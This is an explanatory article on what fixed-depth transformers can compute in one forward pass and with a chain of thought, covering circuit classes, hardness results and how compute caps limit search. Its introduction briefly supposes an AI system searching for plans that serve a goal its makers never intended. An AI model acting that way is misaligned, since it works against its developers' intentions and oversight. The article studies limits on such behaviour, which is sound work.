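# What fixed-depth transformers can compute, with and without a chain of thought, and which kinds of search a compute limit rules out

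## What is a fixed-depth transformer, and how is its computing power measured?

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in a text, passes it through a stack of processing layers, and produces the next piece of text. Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources (time, memory, parallel hardware) needed to solve them. In recent years, theorists have applied it to transformers, treating the transformer as a mathematical model of computation, like the Turing machine, and proving which problems it can and cannot solve.

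A transformer with a hundred layers applies the same hundred layers to every question, easy or hard. It can do more computation only by writing out intermediate text or by running some of its layers again. Theorems about this limit are relevant to AI safety, where one worry is that a system might search through possible plans for one that serves a goal its makers never intended. If someone caps the computation behind each answer, some kinds of search may need more than the cap allows. Finding out which ones requires a precise description of the network and a way to measure what it can compute.

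### From a text to its next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. Kolaitis and Sengupta's *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) defines this vector as the sum of two parts, one that depends on the token and one that depends on its position in the text.

Each layer then updates every vector in two stages. The attention stage moves information between positions. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The score for positions i and j is the product of i's query and j's key, qᵢ · kⱼ, divided by a scaling constant, and it is high when the two match. For each position i, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing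 each result by their total. Position i receives the weighted average of all the values. A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel and adds their results to the vector already at that position.

The feedforward stage handles each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, sets the negative entries to zero, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the result to the original vector.

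Today's language models are decoder-only transformers, in which attention at each position draws only on that position and earlier ones. After the last layer, an output function uses the vector at the final position to pick a token, which completes one forward pass. The software appends the token to the text and starts the next pass. Many of the theorems are about encoders, which lack the restriction on attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that encoders are more powerful than decoders in theory, so a proof that encoders cannot solve a problem also applies to decoders that answer in a single pass.

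### Why information only rises

The network computes the vector at a given position after layer 5 from the vectors after layer 4 at that position and earlier ones, which it computed from vectors after layer 3. No connection runs from layer 5 back to layer 4 at any position. The number of layers therefore sets the length of the longest sequence of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. A longer text adds more operations within each layer but does not lengthen this sequence.

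Results computed at earlier tokens stay available. When the model is working on its 200th token, layer 6 can use what layer 5 computed at the 150th, but only layer 6 and the layers above it can process that result further. To pass a result through the whole stack again, the model has to output it as a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most 17 bits, while the vector it came from may hold thousands of numbers.

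Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define the procedure recursively. If f(x) is the token the network produces for a text x, then f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) is fᵏ(x) with the token f(fᵏ(x)) added at the end. Each intermediate token can then serve as "a kind of recurrent state", which the layers alone do not provide.

A fixed-depth transformer is one whose number of layers does not grow with the length of the input. The same weights define an output for text of any length, although real systems accept only up to some maximum, such as 256,000 tokens.

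### Circuits, and what depth and size measure

Theorists mostly measure the power of such a network by comparing it with Boolean circuits, which work on all their inputs in parallel through a fixed number of stages. A transformer works on all positions in its input the same way. Kolaitis and Sengupta argue that older classifications of languages suit it less well for this reason, because they are based on grammars and on machines that read one symbol at a time.

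A circuit is a loop-free network of gates that takes bits as input. Each gate computes a simple function of the bits that reach it, and a final gate outputs the answer, yes or no. The usual gates are AND, OR and NOT. Some circuits also have majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

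If every gate takes one unit of time and fires as soon as its inputs are ready, the circuit produces its answer in a time equal to its depth, so depth measures serial time. Size, the number of gates, measures total work, because evaluating the gates one by one takes one unit per gate. Both depend on which types of gate are allowed. Checking that 1,024 bits are all 1 takes 1,023 two-input AND gates in a tree of depth 10, or a single AND gate that accepts any number of inputs.

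A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input length. Without further restrictions, such a family can solve problems that no algorithm can. For example, the circuit for length n could ignore its input and output 1 if the nth computer program eventually halts and 0 otherwise. Each circuit is trivial, but no algorithm can determine the right one for every length. Theorists rule out such families by requiring uniformity, which means that a single algorithm with limited resources must build the circuit for every length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, use two versions, one that limits the algorithm to logarithmic memory and a stricter one that amounts to limiting it to logarithmic time. Uniform circuits suit a transformer that uses the same weights for all input lengths. Some theorems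 instead let the vectors grow longer with the input, and those describe a series of ever larger networks.

### The ladder of classes

A circuit class is the set of problems that circuits of a given depth, size and gate type can solve. Theorists compare these classes with others defined by memory or running time. Each class in the table contains the ones above it, and "polynomial" means at most nᶜ for an input of length n and some constant c.

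| Class | What is enough to solve its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size, AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Does the text contain "ab" anywhere? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Does the text have more a's than b's? |
| NC1 | Logarithmic depth, polynomial size, two-input gates | Does a given finite-state machine, which moves between a few states as it reads, accept the text? |
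| L | A logarithmic amount of working memory | Is there a path from s to t in a graph where each node has at most one outgoing edge? |
| NL | The same memory, plus the ability to guess correctly | Is there a path from s to t in any directed graph? |
| NC | Parallel time polynomial in log n, with polynomially many processors | Is the determinant of this matrix of whole numbers zero? |
| P | A polynomial number of steps | Do these rules of the form "if a and b, then c" force a given conclusion? |
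| NP | A polynomial number of steps to check a proposed solution | Can three colours fill this map so that no two neighbours match? |

The entry for L illustrates logarithmic memory. When each node has at most one exit, a machine can follow the path while storing only the current node and a step count, each of which takes about log n bits. In a general graph, the machine must also choose among exits. The N in NL stands for "nondeterministic", which describes an imaginary machine that always makes a good choice if one exists.

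AC0 and TC0 are the only neighbouring classes on the ladder known to differ. AC0 is strictly smaller because its circuits provably cannot compute majority. As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still list as open whether TC0 equals P. AI systems have since settled several old questions in complexity theory, but apparently none of this kind. As of 7 October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of theorems from an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a proof that randomness adds nothing to L, but no separation between classes in the table. In November Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof supplies no technique for separating the ordinary classes. Nearly every claim that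 a transformer cannot do something beyond TC0 therefore depends on the assumption that two classes differ, which almost everyone believes but nobody has proved.

That "unless" relies on the idea of a complete problem. A reduction uses little computation to translate one problem into another, so that the answer to the second also answers the first. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. The best-known complete problems are those for NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow lists among them map colouring, satisfying a logical formula and finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all. The same reasoning applies to smaller classes. Finding a path in a directed graph is complete for NL. Under standard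 assumptions, a transformer that answers in one forward pass can solve only problems in TC0, so if one solved the path problem, every problem in NL would be in TC0. Simulating finite-state machines is complete for NC1, and the problem of if-then rules in the table is complete for P.

### What the theorems assume

These theorems are about simplified transformers, and the simplifications can change the result. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys the assumptions behind the known results to reconcile findings that seem to contradict one another.

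Numerical precision makes the largest difference. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) contain a proof that transformers with infinitely precise numbers can simulate any Turing machine, but no hardware stores such numbers. If the number of bits instead stays constant as the text grows, a head can no longer spread its attention evenly over the text, because the weight on each of n tokens, 1/n, eventually becomes too small to represent. Most theorists use log precision, where the number of bits grows in proportion to log n. For a text of a million tokens, 20 bits are enough to number every position. Merrill and Sabharwal chose log precision in their chain-of-thought paper because it is just enough to represent positions and sums across positions. Real models keep the same number format at every length, so log precision is also an idealisation, though a much milder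 one than infinite precision.

Theorists also simplify attention. Softmax gives every position some weight, which complicates proofs that need a head to retrieve exactly one item. Hard attention gives weight only to positions with the highest score. Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 2 and 1. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Average hard attention gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while unique hard attention picks one of the two tied positions and gives it a weight of 1.

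A network can approximate average hard attention by multiplying all its scores by a large constant. With a factor of 10, the third position's weight falls to about 0.00002. The approximation gets worse as the text grows, though. If about 44,000 positions score 1, instead of a single position, together they receive half of the total weight. Merrill and Sabharwal note in the padding paper that the approximation works for any fixed length but breaks down on longer strings.

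Results can also depend on layer normalisation, the rescaling of vectors that real transformers do at each stage. Some constructions need a variant that picks out part of a vector before rescaling it. In Merrill and Sabharwal's work on chain of thought, the proofs of what transformers can do rely on that variant and on average hard attention, but the proofs of their limits don't depend on either assumption.

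Here, a problem is "expressible" by a type of transformer if some setting of the weights solves it, whether or not training would find that setting. A trained model may therefore still fail at an expressible problem. A proof that a problem is inexpressible rules out every setting of the weights, so no amount of training helps.

The theorems also concern exact answers on every input, as inputs grow without limit. A network that finds the path in 99 per cent of graphs does not solve the problem in this sense, nor does one that succeeds on every graph up to 50 nodes but fails on larger ones. Theorems of this type don't rule out either network, and both might be very useful or dangerous. For inputs up to any fixed length, a large enough network could in principle store a table of all the answers. Fortnow makes the same point about NP: even if P ≠ NP, there may be programs that work fine on the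 problems people care about. Only measurement can show how far the limits affect trained models at realistic sizes.

### Two ways to cap an answer

The running example is the path problem. The input is a list of one-way edges in no particular order, such as 3→8, 1→3, 8→5, and the question is whether a path leads from one named node to another, here from 1 to 5. This is a simple model of search in which the edges are possible moves and the path is a plan.

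The obvious way to check whether a path connects two nodes in a graph is to start at the first node, mark every node one edge away, then every node one edge from those, and so on. This method handles each edge about once, so the total work is small. But each round can start only after the previous one ends, and if the graph has 1,024 nodes and the only path between the two has 1,023 edges, the method needs 1,023 rounds.

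A different method works on all pairs of nodes at once. It starts with a table of the pairs joined by a single edge. It then marks the pairs within two edges of each other by looking for a midpoint linked to both in the table, and repeats this for four edges, eight, and so on. Ten rounds cover every possible path, but each round tests about a billion combinations of start, midpoint and end, for a total of about ten billion operations. This doubling is also why NL lies inside NC.

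One could check every possible route at once, in a number of steps that does not grow with the graph, but the number of routes would have more than 2,600 digits.

A per-answer compute bound caps the computation between a question and its answer, and its effect depends on what it counts. A cap on serial steps limits depth, which rules out the round-by-round method on long paths but allows the doubling method. A cap on total operations limits size, which can rule out the doubling method but allow the round-by-round method.

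In a transformer, too, total work can grow while serial depth stays fixed. A 100-layer model that answers at once has a serial depth of 100 layers, whether the question is ten tokens long or ten thousand. Its total work grows with the length of the question, and at ten thousand tokens each attention head in each layer compares about 50 million pairs of positions. If the model first writes t tokens of reasoning, its serial depth can reach 100 × (t + 1) layers. In the padding paper, Merrill and Sabharwal separate the two quantities by adding meaningless tokens to make the computation wider and repeating layers to make it deeper.

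A limit on total operations also limits serial steps, because every serial step is an operation, but the converse is false. With unlimited size, a constant-depth circuit can answer any yes-or-no question about n bits by giving each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs its own gate. For 100 bits, that takes up to about 10³⁰ gates. A limit on serial steps rules nothing out unless size is also limited, so the circuit classes in the table all combine a limit on depth with a polynomial limit on size.

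## What can a transformer not compute when it must answer at once?

A fixed-depth transformer with log precision that must answer in a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. This class includes counting, sorting and arithmetic on long numbers. Unless TC0 turns out to equal one of the classes above it, it does not include tracking five objects through a long shuffle, finding a path in a directed graph or working through a chain of if-then rules. Researchers reached this result in stages between 2020 and 2023, starting with networks whose attention was much cruder than that of real models.

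### Hard attention and AC0

Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020) proved that transformers with unique hard attention cannot compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. In these transformers, each head at each position reads only one position. Hahn showed that fixing a small share of the input bits can make the output depend on only a bounded number of the others, however long the string. Parity still depends on every remaining bit, so the transformer gets some long strings wrong.

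Softmax attention reads every position, but in a long text each one may have little weight. If a head averages 1,000 bits, flipping one moves the average from, say, 0.500 to 0.501. In Hahn's model, later layers can magnify this difference only by a fixed factor, so as strings grow, the outputs for strings with an odd number of 1s and those with an even number become almost equal. The model therefore can't answer confidently at every length, but a network precise enough to distinguish 0.500 from 0.501 could still answer correctly.

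In 2022 Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank proved that everything a transformer with unique hard attention can recognise lies in AC0. The proof starts by counting the possible vectors. Before the first layer, the vector at a position depends only on the token and the position, so for a text of length n there are at most n times as many possible vectors as there are tokens in the vocabulary. With one head per layer, each new vector depends on two from the layer before, the one at the same position and the one the head reads, so each layer at most squares the number of possibilities. Because the number of layers is fixed, the final number is still polynomial in n, and a label on the order of log n bits is enough to identify any vector. The label's length doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers in the vector have, so the theorem needs no limit on precision.

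Circuits can process such short labels by brute force. A function of c × log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible inputs, so a circuit can store it as a table, with one AND gate for each row and an OR gate over the rows where the answer is 1. To find the position that a head reads, the circuit compares all pairs of scores at once, and an AND gate for each position checks whether that position's score won all its comparisons. Each transformer layer becomes a few layers of gates, so a fixed-depth transformer becomes a fixed-depth circuit.

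Transformers with unique hard attention can compute only problems in AC0, so they can't compute parity or majority, which are both provably outside it. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that these transformers can't compute some problems in AC0 either.

### Why softmax attention stays within TC0

A softmax head averages over the whole text, so its result can depend on all n positions and the counting argument fails. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) restores the argument by assuming log precision. If a vector has a fixed number of entries, each with about log n bits, the whole vector has a constant multiple of log n bits, and a circuit can use lookup tables for any function of one or two vectors. These functions include the score for a pair of positions, the exponential of that score and the entire feedforward stage.

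Only the sums over all positions are left, and these need majority gates. Fixing some inputs of a majority gate to 0 or 1 turns it into a threshold gate, which outputs 1 when at least T of its remaining inputs are 1. To add the two-bit numbers 3, 1 and 2 from three positions, the circuit uses nine threshold gates in parallel, with T running from 1 to 9. Each gate receives every bit worth 2 along two wires and every bit worth 1 along one wire. The first six gates output 1 and the other three output 0, so the sum is 6.

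The same method adds n numbers of c × log₂ n bits. The sum is at most nᶜ⁺¹, so a polynomial number of gates is enough, and they all work at the same time. For 1,000 numbers of 20 bits, one sum takes about a billion gates. This is impractical, but the theorem only requires the circuit to be shallow and polynomial in size. The head then divides one sum by another, and a table can do this too because both numbers are short.

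If each transformer layer becomes, say, ten layers of gates, a 100-layer network becomes a circuit of depth 1,000 at every input length. Doubling the number of layers doubles the circuit's depth, but the circuit is still in TC0. Adding heads or changing the weights doesn't take it out of TC0 either, nor does the restriction on attention in decoders, which only removes terms from the sums.

By 2026, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought placed them inside TC0. Transformers can compute exactly the problems in TC0 if the length of their vectors may grow polynomially with the length of the text. If the vectors have fixed length, transformers may not be able to compute everything in TC0. Attention compares pairs of positions, so its parallel work grows with the square of the text length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*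 (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is unclear how a transformer could do work that grows with the cube. The paper gets an exact match with TC0 by adding padding tokens.

If the number of bits stays constant, the bound drops to AC0, because sums stop growing. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) studied networks that use a fixed floating-point format and have no information about positions. These networks can check whether a text has exactly five a's, but not whether it has more a's than b's. In a format with three significant bits, 8 + 1 gives 9, which rounds back to 8, so a running count stops at 8. In the common 32-bit format, the count stops at about 16.8 million, far more than the number of tokens in a 256,000-token text, so log precision describes real models better for counting at realistic lengths.

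### What fits inside TC0

TC0 circuits can sort lists and multiply long numbers, even though they are shallow. To sort a list, a circuit compares all pairs of numbers at once and then counts, for each number, how many others are smaller. In the list 7, 2, 9, one number is smaller than 7, so 7 goes in second place. To multiply two long numbers, a circuit adds shifted copies of one of them, as in the schoolbook method. Adding many long numbers is more complicated than adding short ones, but constant depth is still enough.

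Division is much harder to fit into constant depth. Building on work from the 1980s, William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Mix Barrington completed the proof around 2002 that TC0 circuits can divide, and can also multiply n numbers together. The main trick is to turn multiplication into addition. Every non-zero remainder modulo 7 is a power of 3. For example, 3² leaves the remainder 2 and 3³ leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, the circuit adds the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves the remainder 5, as does 12. The circuit does this for many small primes in parallel and then reconstructs the product from its remainders, which is the difficult part.

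A problem can also look like search but need only counting. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) analyses a puzzle about connecting boards with sockets. In the version without constraints, one can tell whether a solution exists by checking whether one set of pieces is at least twice as large as another and some board has three or more sockets. This check is in TC0 but not in AC0.

### Shuffling five objects

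Five cups stand in a row, and a list gives n rearrangements to apply in order, such as "swap the first two cups" or "move the last cup to the front and every other cup one place to the right". The problem is to decide whether every cup ends up where it started. The obvious method is to track the cups through the list one step at a time.

A faster method combines each pair of neighbouring rearrangements into one. A list of 1,024 shrinks to 512, then to 256, and after ten rounds only one is left. Five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so a small, fixed-size circuit can combine two rearrangements. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so the problem is in NC1.

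In the 1980s Barrington proved that the problem is also complete for NC1, by showing how to turn any circuit of logarithmic depth into a list of shuffles. Suppose a list A performs a rearrangement a if some statement x is true and changes nothing if x is false, and a list B does the same with b and y. We can then perform A, perform B, undo A and undo B, in that order. If either statement is false, its list changes nothing, and the other list and its reversal cancel. If both are true, the result is "a, b, undo a, undo b", which need not cancel, because the order of shuffles matters.

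Let a move the cups in positions 1 to 5 around the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1, and let b move them around 1→3→5→4→2→1. The combined shuffle then moves them around 1→3→2→5→4→1. This is again a cycle through all five positions, and the combined list performs it only if x and y are both true, so the list works as an AND gate. Adding the reverse of the cycle to the end of a list gives a NOT gate, because the list then changes nothing when the statement is true and moves the cups when it is false. Relabelling the positions turns any such cycle into the one the next gate needs.

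Each level of AND gates makes the list four times as long. A circuit of depth c × log₂ n therefore becomes a list of about n²ᶜ shuffles, which is polynomial in n. If a transformer could solve the shuffle problem in one forward pass at every length, TC0 would contain every problem in NC1. Feng and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of argument for arithmetic problems.

The construction fails for four cups because, after a few levels of repeating "a, b, undo a, undo b", every resulting shuffle changes nothing. The four-cup problem is in TC0, even though following four cups by hand is just as sequential as following five. So a problem that seems to require one step at a time may still have a shallow solution.

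A transformer can imitate the method of combining neighbours for lists of limited length. If each layer does one round, 20 layers are enough for about a million shuffles, and the number of layers limits this method only for longer lists.

### Other problems outside TC0

The same reasoning applies to any problem that is complete for a class above TC0.

| Problem | Complete for | One forward pass cannot solve it unless |
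|---|---|---|
| Composing shuffles of five objects | NC1 | TC0 = NC1 |
| Finding a path when each node has at most one outgoing edge | L | TC0 = L |
| Finding a path in any directed graph | NL | TC0 = NL |
| Horn satisfiability | P | TC0 = P |
| Circuit evaluation | P | TC0 = P |

The argument works only if TC0 circuits can do the translation between problems themselves. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) relies on translating every NL problem into the directed-path problem, which takes only AC0 circuits.

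Horn satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a set of facts, prohibitions and if-then rules is free of contradiction. Each conclusion may trigger the next rule, and the chain can be as long as the list of rules. In circuit evaluation, the task is to find a circuit's output from a description of the circuit and its input bits. Any computation with a polynomial number of steps can be written as a circuit of polynomial size, so a shallow method for evaluating all circuits would yield a shallow method for every problem in P.

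Some of these claims are more secure than others because they rest on weaker assumptions. If TC0 equalled P, it would also equal NC1, L and NL, which lie between the two. The claim about Horn satisfiability therefore rests on the weakest assumption, that TC0 is smaller than P, while the claim about shuffles rests on the strongest.

Merrill and Sabharwal also list "linear equalities" among the problems complete for P. This is correct only if the unknowns must be nonnegative, which makes the problem a form of linear programming. Without that condition, a parallel algorithm can solve the equations in polylogarithmic time using determinants, so the problem is in NC.

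Solving ordinary linear equations is probably still outside TC0, because linear equations can express whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another. Each node gets an unknown equal to the sum of the unknowns of the nodes it points to, divided by twice the number of nodes, with 1 added for the target node. For a four-node graph with edges 1→3, 3→8 and 8→5 and target 5, this gives x₅ = 1, x₈ = 1/8, x₃ = 1/64 and x₁ = 1/512. Since x₁ is not zero, there is a path from 1 to 5. Without the edge 3→8, both x₃ and x₁ would be zero. The division ensures that the equations have exactly one solution even if the graph has loops. A TC0 method for solving linear equations would therefore also determine whether directed paths exist, and TC0 would equal NL.

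### Has anyone proved that the classes differ?

AC0 is provably weaker than TC0, so the limits on unique hard attention and constant precision are unconditional, but the limits in the table depend on unproved separations between complexity classes.

The best proven lower bounds for threshold circuits are only slightly more than linear. In 2019 Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed that a small improvement would be enough to prove that TC0 and NC1 differ. It would suffice to show that, for certain NC1-complete problems and every c above 1, threshold circuits of any large enough depth d need at least n^(1 + 1/cᵈ) wires. Mathematicians have proved such a bound only for c ≈ 2.4.

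AI systems proved many lower bounds in the autumn of 2026, so the question may not stay open for long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviewed the most striking ones in his blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (25 November 2026). OpenAI proved that the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^(9/4) and found almost exactly how many linear gates a Fourier transform needs, but neither result concerns threshold circuits.

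OpenAI's matrix paper also leads to a bound for ordinary Boolean circuits. Any circuit of two-input gates that tests whether a list contains a repeated item needs slightly more than a linear number of gates. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (5 December 2026), from Go Check Yourself, a website that rechecks proofs, gives a computer-checked version of this result. Complexity theorists had long been unable to prove such a bound, but this one doesn't help to separate TC0 from NC1, because a constant-depth circuit can find repeats by comparing all pairs of items at once, which puts the problem in AC0.

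Experts disagree about how soon P ≠ NP will be proved. Aaronson now feels that a proof "is not far". Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity on 3 December that he did not expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine", because there is no good approach to the problem. A proof would not change the table, because it would separate P from NP, which is above it, and not from the classes below it.

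### A limit that needs no conjecture

*Theoretical Limitations of Multi-layer Transformer* (Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu, 2024) proves a limit on ordinary decoders with several layers without any assumption about complexity classes. The task is to look something up in a series of tables. One table might list each employee's manager, the next each manager's building and the last each building's caretaker. A question follows the tables, such as "Who is the caretaker of the building where Anna's manager works?" Answering it takes one lookup per table, and each lookup needs the result of the one before.

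The task is hard for a decoder because of the order of the tables. The entry for Anna comes before the table of buildings, so it cannot use that table. The final position has to do the lookups one after another. If the tables came in the reverse order, each employee's entry could fetch the manager's building before the question. Other neighbouring tables could merge at the same time, so the number of layers needed would grow only with the logarithm of the number of tables. An encoder can use this shortcut whatever the order of the tables, because every position can read every other.

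Chen, Peng and Wu proved that a decoder with L layers can handle L tables in the hard order only if its width grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the input length. Width here means the product of the number of heads, the vector length and the number of bits per entry. A decoder with L + 1 layers can do the same task with a far smaller network.

The proof is about how much information can pass between positions. In a single layer, each head gives the final position one vector, so the width limits the total it receives. If that position hasn't yet computed which row of a table it needs, those vectors would have to summarise the whole table, and a summary much smaller than the table loses some rows. With several layers, what a position sends can depend on what it received earlier, which makes the analysis harder. Chen, Peng and Wu model this as a conversation in which each participant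 holds part of the input and receives messages only from participants holding earlier parts. They then construct, layer by layer, large sets of inputs that have different answers but that the participants cannot tell apart.

This bound is unconditional but much narrower than the conditional ones. For any fixed number of tables, the task lies well inside TC0, and adding a layer makes it easy. The exponent on the input length also shrinks so fast with depth that the bound isn't useful for a 100-layer model. The proof doesn't carry over to encoders. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that extending it would be difficult because a similar bound for encoders would imply new lower bounds for a type of constant-depth circuit that existing proof techniques don't work on.

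## How much computing power does a chain of thought add?

A transformer that answers in a single forward pass probably cannot solve the five-cup shuffle problem for lists of every length. If it can write before it answers, the problem becomes easy. Suppose the cups are A, B, C, D and E, and the list is "move the first cup to third place, swap the third and fourth cups, reverse the row". The model writes down the row after each shuffle:

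ABCDE → BCADE → BCDAE → EADCB

The last row differs from the first, so the answer is no. In each forward pass, the model only has to read the last row it wrote, find the next shuffle in the list and apply it. Each of the 120 possible rows can have its own token, so working through 1,000 shuffles takes about 1,000 tokens.

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and can read as it continues writing. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes t tokens can carry out any computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, so the method works for far more than shuffles.

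### One token for each machine step

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. It has a fixed number of internal states and one or more tapes, which are rows of cells that each hold one symbol. A head on each tape reads one cell at a time. At every step, a fixed table maps the current state and the symbols under the heads to a new state, the symbols to write and the direction each head moves. An ordinary computer program can run on such a machine with at most a polynomial slowdown.

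Let CoT(t) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens before its answer, where t may depend on the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem has three parts:

- TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t)
- CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors
- CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and SPACE(s) is the set it can solve with about s cells of tape. The first part gives problems that a chain of t tokens is enough to solve, and the other two parts limit which problems it can solve.

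To prove the first part, Merrill and Sabharwal give every possible machine step its own token. The token specifies the state the machine enters, the symbols it writes and how its heads move. There are finitely many of these combinations, so they fit in an ordinary vocabulary. The transformer keeps a list of changes instead of writing out the tape, and works out what a cell contains only when the machine reads that cell.

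Suppose a machine is adding 1 to the binary number 011, written in cells 1 to 3 of its tape. It starts at the right and moves left, turning each 1 into a 0 until it finds a 0. It turns that 0 into a 1 and goes back.

| Step | Head is on cell | Symbol there | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | state "carry", write 0, move left |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | state "carry", write 0, move left |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | state "return", write 1, move right |
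| 4 | 2 | ? | |

To produce the fourth token, the network needs the machine's state and the symbol under its head. The state is in the last token. The symbol takes more work:

1. An attention head adds up the moves so far. From cell 3, two moves left and one move right lead to cell 2.
2. Another head looks for the latest earlier step at which the machine was on cell 2. This was step 2.
3. The same head reads off what the machine wrote there, which was a 0. If the machine had never visited the cell, the network would treat it as blank.
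4. The feedforward stage looks up "return" and 0 in the machine's table and outputs the matching token.

The machine's input is on a separate, read-only tape, and the network looks up those symbols directly in the text of the question. All of this takes a fixed number of layers, however long the machine has been running.

### Finding the right cell

The first two items on that list are harder than they look, because attention computes averages. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 50 tokens gets the sum of the moves divided by 50. If the machine is on cell 2 at both the 40th and 50th tokens, the head gets 2/40 = 0.05 at the 40th and 2/50 = 0.04 at the 50th, and the network has to recognise that both values represent the same cell.

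Merrill and Sabharwal's solution, which they call the layer-norm hash, uses layer normalisation, a step already in transformers that rescales every vector to the same length. The network can also compute 1/50 by spreading its attention evenly and giving the first token the value 1 and all others 0. It then has the pair (2/50, 1/50) at one token and (2/40, 1/40) at the other. Both pairs point in the direction of (2, 1), so they are identical after rescaling.

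In full, the hash of a number x is the normalised form of the vector (x, 1, −x, −1). The negative copies make the entries average zero, so that the other half of layer normalisation, which subtracts the average, changes nothing. At position i the network normalises (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i), and the i cancels:

φ(x) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2)

When a query for cell q meets a key for cell k, the score is

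φ(q) · φ(k) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

Setting the score to 1 and squaring both sides gives (q − k)² = 0, so the score reaches its maximum of 1 only if the two cells are the same. A query for cell 2 scores 1 with cell 2, about 0.99 with cell 3 and about 0.95 with cell 1. For this query, an attention head that reads only the highest-scoring positions finds exactly the visits to cell 2.

There may be many such visits, and only the latest one counts. The network therefore subtracts from each score a small penalty that shrinks from one token to the next. The penalty must be small enough that a wrong cell never outscores the right one. Neighbouring cells with high numbers have almost the same hash, and the score for cells 99 and 100 is only about five billionths below 1. Merrill and Sabharwal show that this gap is at least 1/(2i⁴) for cells i and i − 1, and they build a penalty below that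 value by combining 1/i, 1/(i−1), 1/(i−2) and 1/(i−3), all of which attention can compute.

With log precision, the number of bits grows with the text, so the network can always resolve these gaps. The number formats used in practice have a fixed number of bits, so the lookup eventually fails. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, rounded the hashes to common formats and checked when the first error occurs. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is standard in AI, a query for cell 7 returns cell 6. The first error comes at cell 61 in 32-bit numbers and at cell 7,875 in 64-bit numbers. The simulation proves what is possible in principle, but a real model would need another way to keep track of a long tape.

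### Why t tokens cannot do much more

Merrill and Sabharwal derive the upper limits by simulating the transformer on a Turing machine, which stores the keys and values of all positions on its tapes. The machine runs n + t forward passes, each of which reads at most n + t keys and values. This takes about (n + t)² small calculations with short numbers, which gives the bound of t² + n².

The memory bound comes from a slower method. Everything in TC0 is also in L, so a machine can compute the next token from the text so far using logarithmic memory. It computes each new token from scratch, then erases its intermediate work and keeps only the tokens written so far.

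A chain of n tokens can solve every problem that takes linear time on a Turing machine, and none that takes much more than quadratic time, but it is not known which problems between those limits it can solve. A forward pass over a long text does far more work than one step of a Turing machine, and the simulation that gives the lower limit uses almost none of that work.

In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal thought their memory bound for chains of thought was close to the best anyone could prove. A chain of t tokens can carry out any t-step computation, so a much tighter bound would also have shown how to run every such computation in much less memory than t/log t, the record since 1977. In 2025 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams showed that about √(t log t) memory cells are enough, far fewer than the old record. This makes a much tighter bound for chains of thought more plausible.

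### Short, linear and polynomial chains

The computing power a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input. A chain whose length grows only logarithmically adds almost none. The memory bound places transformers with such chains in L, so they cannot solve the path problem for directed graphs unless L equals NL. The bound left open whether they could solve L-complete problems, such as following a path in a graph where each node has at most one exit.

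*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) later ruled out this possibility by showing that transformers with logarithmic chains stay inside TC0. With a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible chains of length log n is polynomial in n, so a circuit can check all of them. For each chain, it checks whether the transformer would write each token given the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that goes with it. Every check is a single forward pass, and all the checks run in parallel, so the circuit's depth stays constant.

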